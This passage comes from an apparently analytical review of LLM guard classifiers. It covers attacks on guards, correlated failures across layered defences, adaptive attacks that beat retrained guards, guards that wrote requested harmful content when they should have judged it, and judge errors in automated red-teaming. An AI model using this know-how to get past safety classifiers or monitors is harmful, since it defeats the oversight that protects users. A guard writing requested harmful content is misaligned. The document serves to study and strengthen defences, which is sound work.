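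The reported 88.88% doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 30, since 26 would be 86.67% and 27 would be 90%. Ghosh and colleagues also say they measured success by checking whether the guard's output contained "unsafe", "Needs Caution" or the name of a harmful category. Taken literally, this would count a guard as beaten whenever it correctly flagged an attack. They presumably meant the opposite, because they later describe the guards with extra training as more resilient. The safest conclusion is that the training appeared to help against the first method.

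Their account of how the guards failed is more useful. Some attacks got a guard to write the toxic content requested instead of judging the request. Most left the guard unable to separate its instructions from the attack, and it then returned nothing, wrote nonsense, or repeated a word or two until it ran out of space. In that state the guard follows neither its own instructions nor the attacker's, but the message may still pass, depending on how the surrounding software handles a malformed answer.

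Ghosh and colleagues also noticed that attacked guards tended to produce a suspicious number of line breaks, whether or not they caught the toxic content. They suggested that a developer could use this as a warning sign, but did not test how such a rule would affect the guards' overall accuracy.

Nvidia's researchers only partly addressed their guards. They sent the attacks straight to the guards and scored the guards' answers, but they chose both methods because people use them to draw toxic content out of main models. The strings in the second method were found by searching for text that worked on open chat models such as Llama 2, Vicuna and Gemma. Ghosh and colleagues could not produce strings made specifically for NeMo, so its perfect score shows only that attacks made for other models failed against it. An attacker who could work on NeMo directly might have done better.

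OpenAI's hijacking test of gpt-oss-safeguard has the reverse problem. It included orders that conflicted with the guard's instructions but gave the guard nothing to judge. Both companies have therefore published tests that targeted their own guards, but neither test used text written to change the guard's verdict on a particular message.

### Red-teamers who use guards to keep score

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Interviewees mentioned guards and similar classifiers as tools for sorting prompts and scoring replies. One used OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts in existing data, then kept only those that drew a reply Llama Guard classified as harmful.

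That is a sensible way to deal with a large collection, but it hides the guard's failures. Suppose a red team sends 100 attacks to the homework tutor and uses a copy of the tutor's output guard to count the essays. If 20 attacks produce an essay and the guard recognises 15 of them, the red team reports 15 successes and counts the other five as failures. The developer most needs to see those five, because they got an essay out of the main model and would also have passed the guard.

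The obvious remedy is to have people read the replies, but only eight of the 22 interviewees included any human evaluation. It may not be practical for large projects, such as a contest one interviewee helped to run, which produced more than two million chats. Another interviewee scored attacks with three automatic methods because any one of them could be inconsistent. The interviewee who had used Llama Guard said that researchers should test such judges strictly before relying on them. These people knew that a guard used as a judge makes mistakes, but whether an attacker can cause those mistakes is a separate concern.

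Their idea of red-teaming also mostly left out guards. Twenty of the 22 saw it as searching a vast number of possible prompts for ones that get a bad response from a model. Ten worked with existing collections of prompts. Such a prompt can get past a guard by luck, but nobody has revised it in response to that guard. An attacker who addresses a guard will usually want several tries, as Aransentin did, but most of the interviewees studied only single messages.

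None of this shows that red-teamers in general neglect guards. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked about datasets, so an interviewee who had attacked a guard might not have mentioned it. They also excluded work on security exploits when recruiting interviewees, which may have ruled out some of the people most likely to have attacked a guard. Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three came from industry.

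One interviewee said OpenAI cut off their laboratory's access after flagging its red-teaming work as a breach of the terms of use. Outsiders testing a company's guard have to send it many messages that look like attacks, so without the company's permission they may lose access before they finish.

### What laboratories and institutes disclose

Red teams that work with the laboratories don't have that problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the safeguards of new models, often together with the companies that make them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies names OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers among the systems his team had attacked. The classifiers are guards, so in that case the guard was openly one of the team's targets.

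Davies does not say in the talk how the attacks dealt with the guards. He is interested in universal jailbreaks, which he defines as methods that bypass a model's safeguards and consistently produce accurate, harmful information. Both this definition and his measure of difficulty, the time his team needs to find an attack, apply to the whole system. He lists separate classifiers and extra training of the main model as two ways companies have made attacks harder, but he does not say which of them failed in any particular attack.

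If the team gets a harmful answer out of a system with a working guard, the guard must have let something through. The team probably also adapted its attacks to the guard, since Davies says attackers became more sophisticated each time the defenders made progress. But adapting to a guard can mean evading it, as the winning teams did at SaTML. Nothing in the talk shows that AISI's red-teamers wrote text for a guard to obey or believe.

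Some jailbreaks may not involve a guard. Davies says that companies have concentrated their protection on a narrow set of requests, such as those about biological misuse, and that the same model is much easier to break on other harmful subjects. When someone gets a chatbot to write something toxic and posts it online, no guard may have been checking for that kind of text, so the post shouldn't count as evidence that guards are easy to fool.

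The companies probably know which layer failed in AISI's tests. Davies says that his team reported its attacks to OpenAI and Anthropic and worked with them on fixes, and it is hard to fix a safeguard without knowing which one let the attack through. The companies have good reasons to keep the attacks secret, but for each successful one they could publish less sensitive facts, such as which guards checked the text, what verdict each returned, and whether the attack contained any text written for a guard. The SaTML organisers released far more than this, though they had only six-character secrets to protect.

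## Whether layers fail together

The homework tutor has three layers of protection: an input guard, a main model instructed not to write essays, and an output guard. A student gets an essay only if all three fail on the same attempt. Engineers call this layering defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares it with nuclear safety, where operators have emergency plans as well as reliable plants, and argues that AI needs it because no single safety technique is dependable enough. An extra layer helps less if it tends to fail on the same messages as the others.

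### What an attack has to achieve

An attack succeeds end to end when the input guard passes the message, the main model answers it, the output guard passes the answer, and the attacker can use the answer. The probability of this is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(I)\,P(M \mid I)\,P(O \mid I, M)\,P(U \mid I, M, O)$$

where $I$, $M$, $O$ and $U$ are those four events in order, and the vertical bar means "given that". The output guard's factor, for example, covers only answers to messages that have already got past the input guard and the main model. The output guard may miss far more of those answers than it misses in an ordinary test.

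Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, use almost the same definition. They point out that earlier studies had mostly attacked the main model alone, which made the attacks look more successful than they would be in practice. Nearly every attack they tried could be detected by at least one of their filters. That is encouraging, but a developer who installs a single filter may not have picked one that detects a given attack.

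In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) are stricter about whether the answer is usable. They judge it against the attacker's original request, not the altered message the attacker sent, and count only answers that get the highest possible score for harm. A reply that starts by complying but contains nothing useful therefore counts as a failed attack.

Fooling a guard may cause no harm by itself, as Gorman argued in the GPT-Eliezer thread. If the tutor's input guard lets through a request for an essay, the main model may still offer only an outline.

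The changes that fool a guard can also spoil the request. Suppose the student rewords his message so that it looks like a request for an outline. The guard may pass it, but the main model may also read it as a request for an outline and write one. Xin and colleagues found that some of the more advanced attacks evaded the filters but succeeded less often overall. McKenzie and colleagues found that the main model's answers sometimes became less helpful or went off topic when a message also had to get past guards.

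### Why separate pass rates are not enough

Suppose a developer tests one kind of attack on each of the tutor's layers separately. It gets past the input guard 10% of the time, gets a usable essay from the main model 20% of the time, and gets that essay past the output guard 10% of the time. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through all three is

$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.002$$

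or 2 attempts in every 1,000.

But the layers could have the same pass rates and fail on the same attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, the input guard might pass 100, the main model might write essays for those 100 and another 100, and the output guard might miss the essays from the same 100 that the input guard passed. Each layer's pass rate still matches what the developer measured, but 100 attempts, or 10%, now succeed. The total can't be higher, because the strictest layers let only 10% through. It could also be zero, if the messages that get past one layer never get past another. The developer can't tell which of these is true from the three rates alone, so he has to send the same attacks through all the layers and count how many succeed.

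For two layers that judge the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the layers' failure rates, $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how much each layer's result varies from one attack to the next, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and positive if they tend to fail together. Two guards that each miss 10% of attacks will both miss 1% of them if $\rho$ is 0 and 4.6% if $\rho$ is 0.4. With the higher correlation, the second guard still cuts the misses by more than half, but a developer who multiplied the rates would expect it to cut them by 90%.

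Real guards can be far from independent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied guards that check the actions an AI agent proposes to take, such as deleting a database. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 that a guard should block. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the 560 would have got past both judges. In fact 5.2% did, which gives a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.43 between their misses.

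Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{all fail})}{\ln g}$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. Two fully independent layers give $n = 2$. The two judges give 1.32, so on this scale the second judge added about a third of a layer.

### What happens when someone attacks the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated attack that adapted to the defences it faced, whereas nobody was trying to fool Yang's judges. They put seven layers around Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model: a guard model, two probes, two filters that look for unusual text, an added instruction encouraging refusal, and a method that queries the main model with several altered copies of a message and takes a vote.

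The red team attacked each layer separately with 100 harmful requests and recorded which requests succeeded. If the whole stack failed only on the requests that beat every layer, the six layers other than the guard model would have a combined failure rate of 47.3%. When the red team attacked the six together, the rate was 57.3%. The best of the six had a failure rate of 64.7% alone, so adding the other five reduced it by about 7 percentage points instead of the predicted 17.

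Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to the way the layers interact. Chance may also explain some of it, because their attack doesn't succeed on the same requests every time it runs. The prediction counts only requests on which the attack succeeded in six separate runs, which makes the prediction low. Either way, a developer who relied on the prediction would think the stack safer than it was.

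Combining layers also blocked more harmless requests than the separate tests suggested. The full seven-layer stack refused 83% of harmless requests, but when each layer was tested alone, only 60% were refused by at least one layer.

The full stack failed on only 2.3% of the harmful requests, and the guard model provided most of that protection. Against the guard alone, the same attack succeeded 3% of the time. But a different automated attack succeeded against the guard 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth as many tries. A measured failure rate for a guard or a whole stack therefore applies only to the kind of attack used to measure it.

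### The argument that guards share the main model's weaknesses

There is a common argument for expecting layers to fail together. Malwarebytes (2025) quotes a December 2023 guide in which OpenAI warned developers that language models used as guardrails "have the same vulnerabilities as your base LLM call itself". Zenity Labs' *Breaking down AgentKit's Guardrails* makes a similar objection to a guard that checks a chatbot's answers for invented facts, because the judge is still a model with similar biases and blind spots. The full argument goes something like this:

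1. The guard and the main model are both language models, often with related base models and similar training text.
2. Such models tend to make mistakes on the same inputs.
3. An attack that beats the main model exploits one of these common weaknesses.
4. Therefore, an attack that beats the main model will tend to beat the guard as well.

Premise 1 is true of most of the guards discussed so far, though not of probes. The tutor's developer could even use one model for both jobs.

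There is good general evidence for premise 2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially when the models share a developer or base architecture, or when they are individually accurate. It mainly measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This measure means little for guards that can answer only "safe" or "unsafe", because two such guards will always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. But the results were similar with a second measure, which also included questions only one of the models got wrong and is closer to what a developer needs to know.

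Premise 3 is the weakest because the two models have different tasks. The main model either helps with a request or refuses, while the guard classifies whether a text breaks a rule. A model that writes a forbidden essay under pressure might still classify the request correctly if asked to. The pressure might even make the request easier for a guard to detect.

This seems to have happened in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment. They collected 800 messages from their first attack and sent them to every layer. Without defences, the main model gave a harmful answer to 73.5% of them. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800, so it did not have the same vulnerabilities as the main model. The guard did worse against the second attack, so some weaknesses may overlap. But OpenAI's warning is too strong if taken literally.

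The argument is more convincing for two guards that do the same job, as Yang's judges did. Even then, a high correlation doesn't prove that they share a weakness, because some items are harder to judge than others. Suppose a student asks the tutor for a sample paragraph under each heading of his outline. The policy allows outlines and single sample sentences but forbids complete essays. This request is somewhere in between, so any guard might get it wrong, whoever trained it.

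Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to allow for this by running the same attack repeatedly on the main model with no defences. The sets of requests that succeeded in different runs had an average correlation of 0.62, because some requests were easier to get answered than others and the attack kept succeeding on them. None of the 21 pairs of layers had a correlation clearly above that. Yang's estimates of how much of the judges' joint failure was due to difficult cases ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

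The better fix depends on why two guards fail together. If the cause is similar training, replacing one of them with a guard from elsewhere should help. If the cause is a policy that is unclear about sample paragraphs, the developer would do better to rewrite the policy.

### Making the layers different

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing a guard with different training, perhaps by buying it from another company, would make the layers less likely to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests that it would help somewhat. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that judge which of two answers is better, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Yang's results were similar. Pairs of Anthropic's Claude models were equivalent to 1.21 to 1.32 independent layers, and pairs that included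 a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were equivalent to 1.31 to 1.43, a difference that Yang does not count as evidence of an advantage. None of these comparisons pairs a guard with the main model it protects, where different training might matter more.

A guard can fail together with a chatbot even though its output is much narrower. A guard that answers only true or false still has to read the message, and it can misread it in the same way as the main model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with cheaper and faster judges, called decision models, at grading work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The causes could include literal reading, similar training or disagreement among the human graders, and the study could not separate them. Grading is not the same as screening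 for harm, but the result is a reason not to assume that a different kind of judge will make different mistakes.

A developer can also show each guard a different part of the conversation. McKenzie and colleagues let their output guards see only the main model's reply, so that text that fooled the input guard would not also reach the output guard directly. Anthropic's combined guard sees both the user's message and the reply. If the tutor's output guard also sees the student's message, it has more context to judge the reply, but the student can then write to both guards directly. Hiding the message gives only partial protection, because the message still influences the reply. McKenzie and colleagues did not test guards that see both, so their study doesn't show how much the separation helped.

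The best evidence that layers can fail separately comes from combining different mechanisms. Anthropic found that a probe and a small text classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and did much better than a pair of text classifiers. The probe was trained on the same kind of examples as the classifiers, but its scores were less correlated with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores were with each other. This suggests that the probe detected something in the main model's activations that the classifiers missed in the text.

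Yang found something similar with 174 fixed rules that search a proposed action for certain text patterns. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions they should have caught, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. 1.3% of the actions got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if the misses were independent. Yang detected no correlation between the misses but does not call them independent, because the planned statistical tests did not establish that.

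A layer can be independent of the others and still be of little use. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions involving cloud computing and similar systems, which they did not cover. After Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rules caught more actions, but every combination of three judges was already catching those, so the stack as a whole caught nothing new. For the tutor, a fixed limit on reply length would be a useful rule of this kind because no wording in the student's message could change it, although he could still ask for his essay a paragraph at a time.

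Probes have limits too. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes caught 89 of 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none of 300 after the attack adapted to it. Their other probe and one of the text filters blocked none of the 800 messages in the experiment that sent every layer the same messages. Both therefore gave the same results as the main model with no defences, so the correlation between them was 1. This correlation is not evidence of a deep common weakness.

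### The FAR.AI and AISI study

McKenzie and colleagues, mainly from the research organisation FAR.AI and from AISI, built a complete layered system from open models and attacked it, in a study published at AAAI, a large AI conference. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already protect some models with layered systems, but outsiders can't take those systems apart.

The main model was Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode switched off. An input guard scored each message and an output guard scored each complete reply, and the system returned nothing if either score exceeded a threshold. The guards had to be smaller than the main model, because a developer would want to limit costs and delays. McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that every version of the system refused 15% of harmless requests. They admit this rate is too high for most real products, so the conditions favoured the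 defence.

The study compared four specialised guards (WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and Google's ShieldGemma) with two general models, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, prompted with a few examples. It used three published attacks that don't account for guards. Each attack made several attempts at every request, as many as 40 in one case, and counted as successful if any attempt worked.

The requests came from two collections. StrongREJECT has 313 requests on subjects such as illegal goods, violence and disinformation. ClearHarm has especially dangerous requests with no legitimate use. Most of the systems did worse on ClearHarm, even though its requests might seem easier for guards to catch.

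ShieldGemma was the best specialised guard overall, but Gemma 2 did better, and none of the three attacks succeeded against it on ClearHarm. This is surprising because Google made ShieldGemma by further training the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as a guard. McKenzie and colleagues did not find out why the specialised model did worse. The tutor's developer should at least test an ordinary model with a good prompt before assuming that a purpose-built guard will be better.

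The defence had a zero failure rate against attacks that weren't designed to get past the guards, but it failed on 71% of the ClearHarm requests under an attack designed for layered systems.

This doesn't prove that the guards and the main model had the same weaknesses. Someone who designs an attack for a layered system looks for messages that beat every layer at once, and may find them even if they are very rare among ordinary attacks. For the same reason, Yang warns that a low correlation on a fixed set of examples doesn't protect against an attacker who targets the cases that all the layers miss. The layers did make the attack harder, though, since it succeeded less often than one of the ordinary attacks did on the unguarded main model.

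### Advice to defenders

McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers avoid revealing which layer blocked a message, since this gives an attacker useful feedback. A refusal should look the same whether it comes from a guard or from the main model. One way is to have the main model write the refusal after a guard blocks the message. They also suggest sending every message through all the layers, even if the input guard has already rejected it, so that a quick refusal doesn't reveal which layer blocked it. This uses extra computing on messages the developer will refuse anyway.

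A company can follow this advice and still publish which of its guards failed in a red team's tests. If it publishes the results after fixing the problem, they will help an attacker much less than an immediate answer to each attempt would.

McKenzie and colleagues also advise companies not to release their guards or closely related models, either as open models or through public moderation services, because an attacker who has a copy of one can practise on it without the developer noticing. For the same reason, they suggest training guards on private data or starting from a base model that nobody outside the company has. Different training may therefore be worthwhile even if it does little to reduce ordinary mistakes.

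Many developers can't follow this advice because they depend on guards that anyone can download. Fortune (2025) reported that some security experts thought the way OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard could create new vulnerabilities and give companies a false sense of security. But the open release also let Kanwat test the smaller version and find manipulations that worked on it. A developer who keeps the tutor's guard private prevents students from practising on a copy, but he also prevents independent researchers from looking for its faults, so he will have to arrange that testing himself.

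## Error rates of guards and how tests distort them

A developer who tests the tutor's guard himself needs at least two numbers. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the guard lets pass, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks:

$$m = \frac{\text{harmful items passed}}{\text{all harmful items}}, \qquad f = \frac{\text{harmless items blocked}}{\text{all harmless items}}$$

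"Harmful" means whatever the policy forbids, so for the tutor it includes a request for a finished essay. The two rates have different denominators, and neither depends on the share of messages that are harmful, so they are easy to misread when harmful messages are rare.

### Trading misses for false alarms

Suppose the developer collects 100 essay requests and 900 permitted messages, has a guard score all of them, and tries three thresholds. (These numbers are invented.)

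| Block if the score exceeds | Essay requests missed | Miss rate | Permitted messages blocked | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 5% | 180 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20% | 45 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 45 | 45% | 9 | 1% |

The guard is the same in every row. A company selling it could truthfully advertise a 5% miss rate or a 1% false-alarm rate, but a buyer could not get both at once.

Researchers often summarise a guard's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUROC. This is the chance that the guard gives a higher score to a randomly chosen harmful item than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Kanwat measured 0.81 for Shieldstral, a guard from Mistral with 3 billion parameters. With a threshold of 0.5, Shieldstral caught 47% of the harmful items in the same sample and blocked 5.9% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would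 catch more, but the scores of harmful and harmless items overlap too much for any threshold to separate them well.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a more familiar summary but a worse one, because it depends on how many of the test prompts are harmful. When Young tested ten guards, the version of Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion parameters was right 59.9% of the time and the version with 8 billion only 48.4%. The smaller model got 57.6% of the harmful prompts and 64.1% of the harmless ones right, while the larger got 21.8% and 97.3%. Averaging the two figures for each model gives about 60% for both. The smaller model was more accurate mainly because it blocks more often, which helps in a test where 65% of the prompts are harmful, though Young suggests that smaller guards may generalise better. If nearly all the messages were harmless, the larger model would be right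 about 97% of the time and the smaller one about 64%.

### Five guards in a million messages

The five guards in Kanwat's comparison of attacks made many mistakes before anyone attacked them. Four judged 600 harmful and 600 harmless items from public collections, and gpt-oss-safeguard, which Kanwat had to pay to use, judged 200 of each.

| Guard | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 10.7% | 27.8% |
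| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 37.7% | 15.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 43.5% | 12.0% |
| Shieldstral, 3 billion | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 72.0% | 2.8% |

Ranking these guards by miss rate gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by false-alarm rate, so much of the difference between them may be in strictness. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which Kanwat counted as a block. Counting it as a pass could only have raised its miss rate and lowered its false-alarm rate. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards on users' prompts, main models' reasoning and their final replies, and also found very different balances between the two errors.

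The miss rates also help show how much Kanwat's attack results matter, because those results cover only items that the guard had flagged before the attack. ShieldGemma passed 432 of its 600 harmful items without any attack.

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. A guard with Qwen3Guard's error rates would miss 107 of the harmful messages and wrongly block about 277,700 harmless ones, or 27.8%. A guard with ShieldGemma's rates would miss 720 harmful messages but wrongly block only about 28,000 harmless ones.

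The share of blocked messages that really are harmful is called precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h(1-m)}{h(1-m) + (1-h)f}$$

Here $h$ is the share of all messages that are harmful, 0.001 in this example. Precision is about 0.3% with Qwen3Guard's rates, or one harmful message in about 312 blocked, and 1% with ShieldGemma's, or one in about 101. Replacing ShieldGemma with Qwen3Guard would catch 613 more harmful messages and block about 250,000 more harmless ones, roughly 400 for each additional harmful message caught.

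Given these figures, a developer could not reasonably let either guard refuse users outright. A guard that catches 893 of the 1,000 would need a false-alarm rate below 0.09% for even half of its blocks to be correct. The developer could instead use such a guard only to choose which messages a stronger guard should check, as Anthropic does with its probe.

The tutor has an easier problem because essay requests are common. If 200 of every 1,000 messages ask for an essay, a guard with a 10.7% miss rate and a 27.8% false-alarm rate catches about 179 of them and wrongly blocks about 222 of the other 800. Nearly 45% of its blocks are then correct, even though its error rates have not changed.

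A few changed verdicts can also shift precision a great deal. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a guard developer's own paper, compares two test set-ups on the same 945 replies, of which 6.5% were harmful. One set-up produced 15 more false alarms and one more miss than the other. The false-alarm rate rose only from 2.6% to 4.3%, but precision fell from 0.689 to 0.568.

Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms than Kanwat's test did, because his harmless items came partly from XSTest and OR-Bench-hard, two collections of items that guards tend to block by mistake. Shieldstral blocked 51.5% of a sample from OR-Bench-hard but only 5.8% of a set of harmless texts such as forms, chat logs and lists of frequently asked questions. The figure of 277,700 false alarms is therefore probably too high for a real chatbot. But even if the actual false-alarm rate were a tenth of the measured one, the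 guard would still block about 31 harmless messages for each harmful one it caught.

The miss rates are no more certain, because the harmful items also came from public collections, and real users may word forbidden requests more or less bluntly than the people who compiled those collections.

### Public prompts and new ones

A guard may do well on a public collection because its developer trained it on the same prompts. In November 2025, Young looked for signs of this by comparing how ten freely downloadable guards did on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Each guard judged each prompt once. Nine of the guards came from Meta, Google, IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba and Allen AI, and the tenth was a community version of Llama Guard.

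Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and only 33.8% of the new ones. Every other guard for which Young gives both figures also did worse on the new prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

Young argues that the drops are consistent with overfitting to public benchmarks, and that the benchmark prompts may have leaked into the guards' training data. He says he can't prove this because the two sets of prompts differ in other ways. The share of harmless prompts differs enough to produce a drop by itself. By Young's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard that labeled every prompt harmless would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one.

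It is fairer to compare the harmful prompts alone. Young doesn't report those figures separately, but his totals confine them to narrow ranges. (His counts for individual collections add up to 100 too many, but the totals fit his results for these three guards.)

| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
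| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy is real, since it caught about nine in ten of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the new ones. Llama Guard's 26-point drop comes mostly from the mix of prompts, because it is a permissive guard and the new set had few harmless prompts for it to get right. Young suggests that Granite Guardian may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely, because its accuracy dropped least. Granite Guardian caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, but it still missed about half the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones.

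Leakage is one explanation for Qwen3Guard's drop, but the new prompts were also harder. Many of the public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while many of the new ones give a professional reason for asking. Young's results suggest that difficulty matters a good deal, because guards also made many errors on some public prompts. Across all the guards, the error rate on JailbreakBench, a well-known public benchmark, was between 8.9% and 27.8% depending on the category, but it was 56.9% and 54.8% on two public collections of jailbreaks. Publication alone therefore doesn't seem to make a prompt easy for guards.

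Some of the new prompts also test the guards on a rule they may not have been given. In one, a bereaved customer asks for a refund after the deadline, and Young counts it as an error if the guard lets the message through. A shop might well want its guard to block that message, but it falls outside the scope of a guard that screens for violence, weapons and crime.

To test for leakage, a researcher could write new prompts that are as blunt as the public ones and cover the same subjects. If a guard still did much worse on the new prompts, their difficulty would no longer explain the gap.

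Two guards in Young's test sometimes answered a request instead of judging it. Nvidia's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 did it in 11.1%. Some of these answers were harmful, including disinformation articles and scripts for manipulating people. But Young found the cases with a program that looked for long, conversational responses, and he checked only a sample by hand. In one of his examples, Nemotron plays a customer-service agent and offers to process a return. In another, Granite Guardian writes a news story announcing that coffee makes people immortal. The guards therefore probably produced harmful content less often than the two percentages suggest.

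Such answers also make the miss rate ambiguous. Young writes in one place that Granite Guardian 3.2 allowed 12.5% of harmful prompts and in another that it missed 51%. Perhaps the lower figure counts only the harmful prompts it clearly judged "safe" and the higher one counts every harmful prompt it did not block, but Young does not explain the difference.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Young gave every guard the same prompts and did not rewrite any that a guard blocked. A fixed test like this is easy to run and repeat, so it is useful for checking whether an update has made a guard worse, but it gives a poor estimate of how the guard will do against someone who is trying to beat it.

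Attacks usually get into a published collection because they worked on some earlier system. Developers can then train new guards on the collection or on similar attacks, so a high score mostly shows that the old attacks have stopped working, and an attacker who notices this will try something else. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add in *The Attacker Moves Second* that automated attacks can give equally misleading results. Researchers often take a general-purpose attack from earlier work, run it with little computing power, and don't adjust it to the defence they are testing.

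An adaptive test lets the attacker study the defence and revise the attack until it works or the budget runs out. Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 published defences they tested this way, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break.

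Kanwat tried to repair the guard Shieldstral by retraining it on attacks related to those in a fixed test. He kept the kinds of attack used in the test out of the training data. Before the retraining, 75% of the test attacks got past the guard. Afterward, 0.8% did, or 1.6% when he repeated the training.

He next chose 50 harmful items that the retrained guard flagged and ran two automated searches on each. One tried 684 prepared attacks per item and beat the guard on 4 of the 50. The other made at most 300 attempts per item but used the guard's scores to decide what to try next, and it beat the guard on 47.

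This suggests that an adaptive attacker does more than make a large number of attempts. If each of the 684 prepared attacks had an independent 0.8% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work on a given item would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{684} \approx 0.996$$

The prepared attacks would then have beaten the guard on nearly every item, but they beat it on only 8%. The attempts were evidently not independent, because when one prepared attack fails on an item, similar ones tend to fail too. The second search could abandon attacks that weren't working, and most of its successes were of a type rare in the guard's training and absent from the fixed test.

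Feedback may explain only part of the difference, because the second search also had more text to draw on, and every success used some of the extra text. The second search also received the guard's exact score, whereas a student using the tutor sees only whether his message was refused. The 47 out of 50 is therefore not an estimate of how often students would succeed.

Even the result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker. If Kanwat had run only the search with the prepared attacks, he might have concluded that the repair had worked.

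### False wins at a bank

An adaptive search can improve only with feedback on which attacks are working. When there are thousands of attempts, this feedback usually comes from another model, whose mistakes affect both the search and the final count of successful attacks.

Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*. They trained a language model to attack guarded financial-services systems. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 12 attacks for each of four goals. For goals that involved breaking a policy, a judge model scored the replies from 0 to 1 for compliance with it, and a score below 0.25 counted as a win. Lower scores earned the attacking model larger rewards, so if the judge rewarded the wrong thing, the model could learn to produce more of it.

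When Liu and colleagues checked some early tests by hand, they found that the automatic count of bypasses could exceed the number they confirmed. Sometimes the guard had been unavailable, or the software had let a message through because a check had failed. The judge could also count an attack as successful when the reply was a proper refusal or broke a rule other than the one the attack targeted.

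The judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, gave a reason for each score. In 274 of the attacks it scored as successful, the reason suggested that the reply had done something wrong but unrelated to the attack's goal. One of the researchers read the goal, the success criterion and the reply in all 274 cases and found that none of the attacks had achieved its goal.

That does not mean the judge was usually wrong, because Liu and colleagues picked these wins for looking suspicious and do not estimate how common such errors were among all the attacks. They also relied on a single reviewer from their own team.

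A failed attack can still reveal a problem that matters to the bank. In a hypothetical example, an attack asks for a chocolate-cake recipe, and the reply instead gives someone's email address and phone number. The red team should record this as a leak of personal data, so that whoever fixes it works on the right rule.

A second judge, the commercial decision model Jev, rejected 223 of the 274 false wins, or 81%. On a larger set of recorded attacks, it accepted only 66.5% of the wins that Opus had credited. Some of the wins it rejected were presumably false, but others may have been real, and nobody had labelled the larger set by hand to check.

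### Eight ways to count the same replies

Even a judge that scores against the right goal needs a definition of success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the scoring model. Thirty-nine papers used classifiers for scoring, most often Llama Guard.

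Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice matters. They applied two published attacks to two of Meta's chat models, with no guard in front, using the same 520 harmful requests each time. They scored the resulting 2,080 replies with eight evaluators taken from the papers. One of the researchers also hand-labelled the 1,040 replies to the first attack and found 48 successes, or 4.6%.

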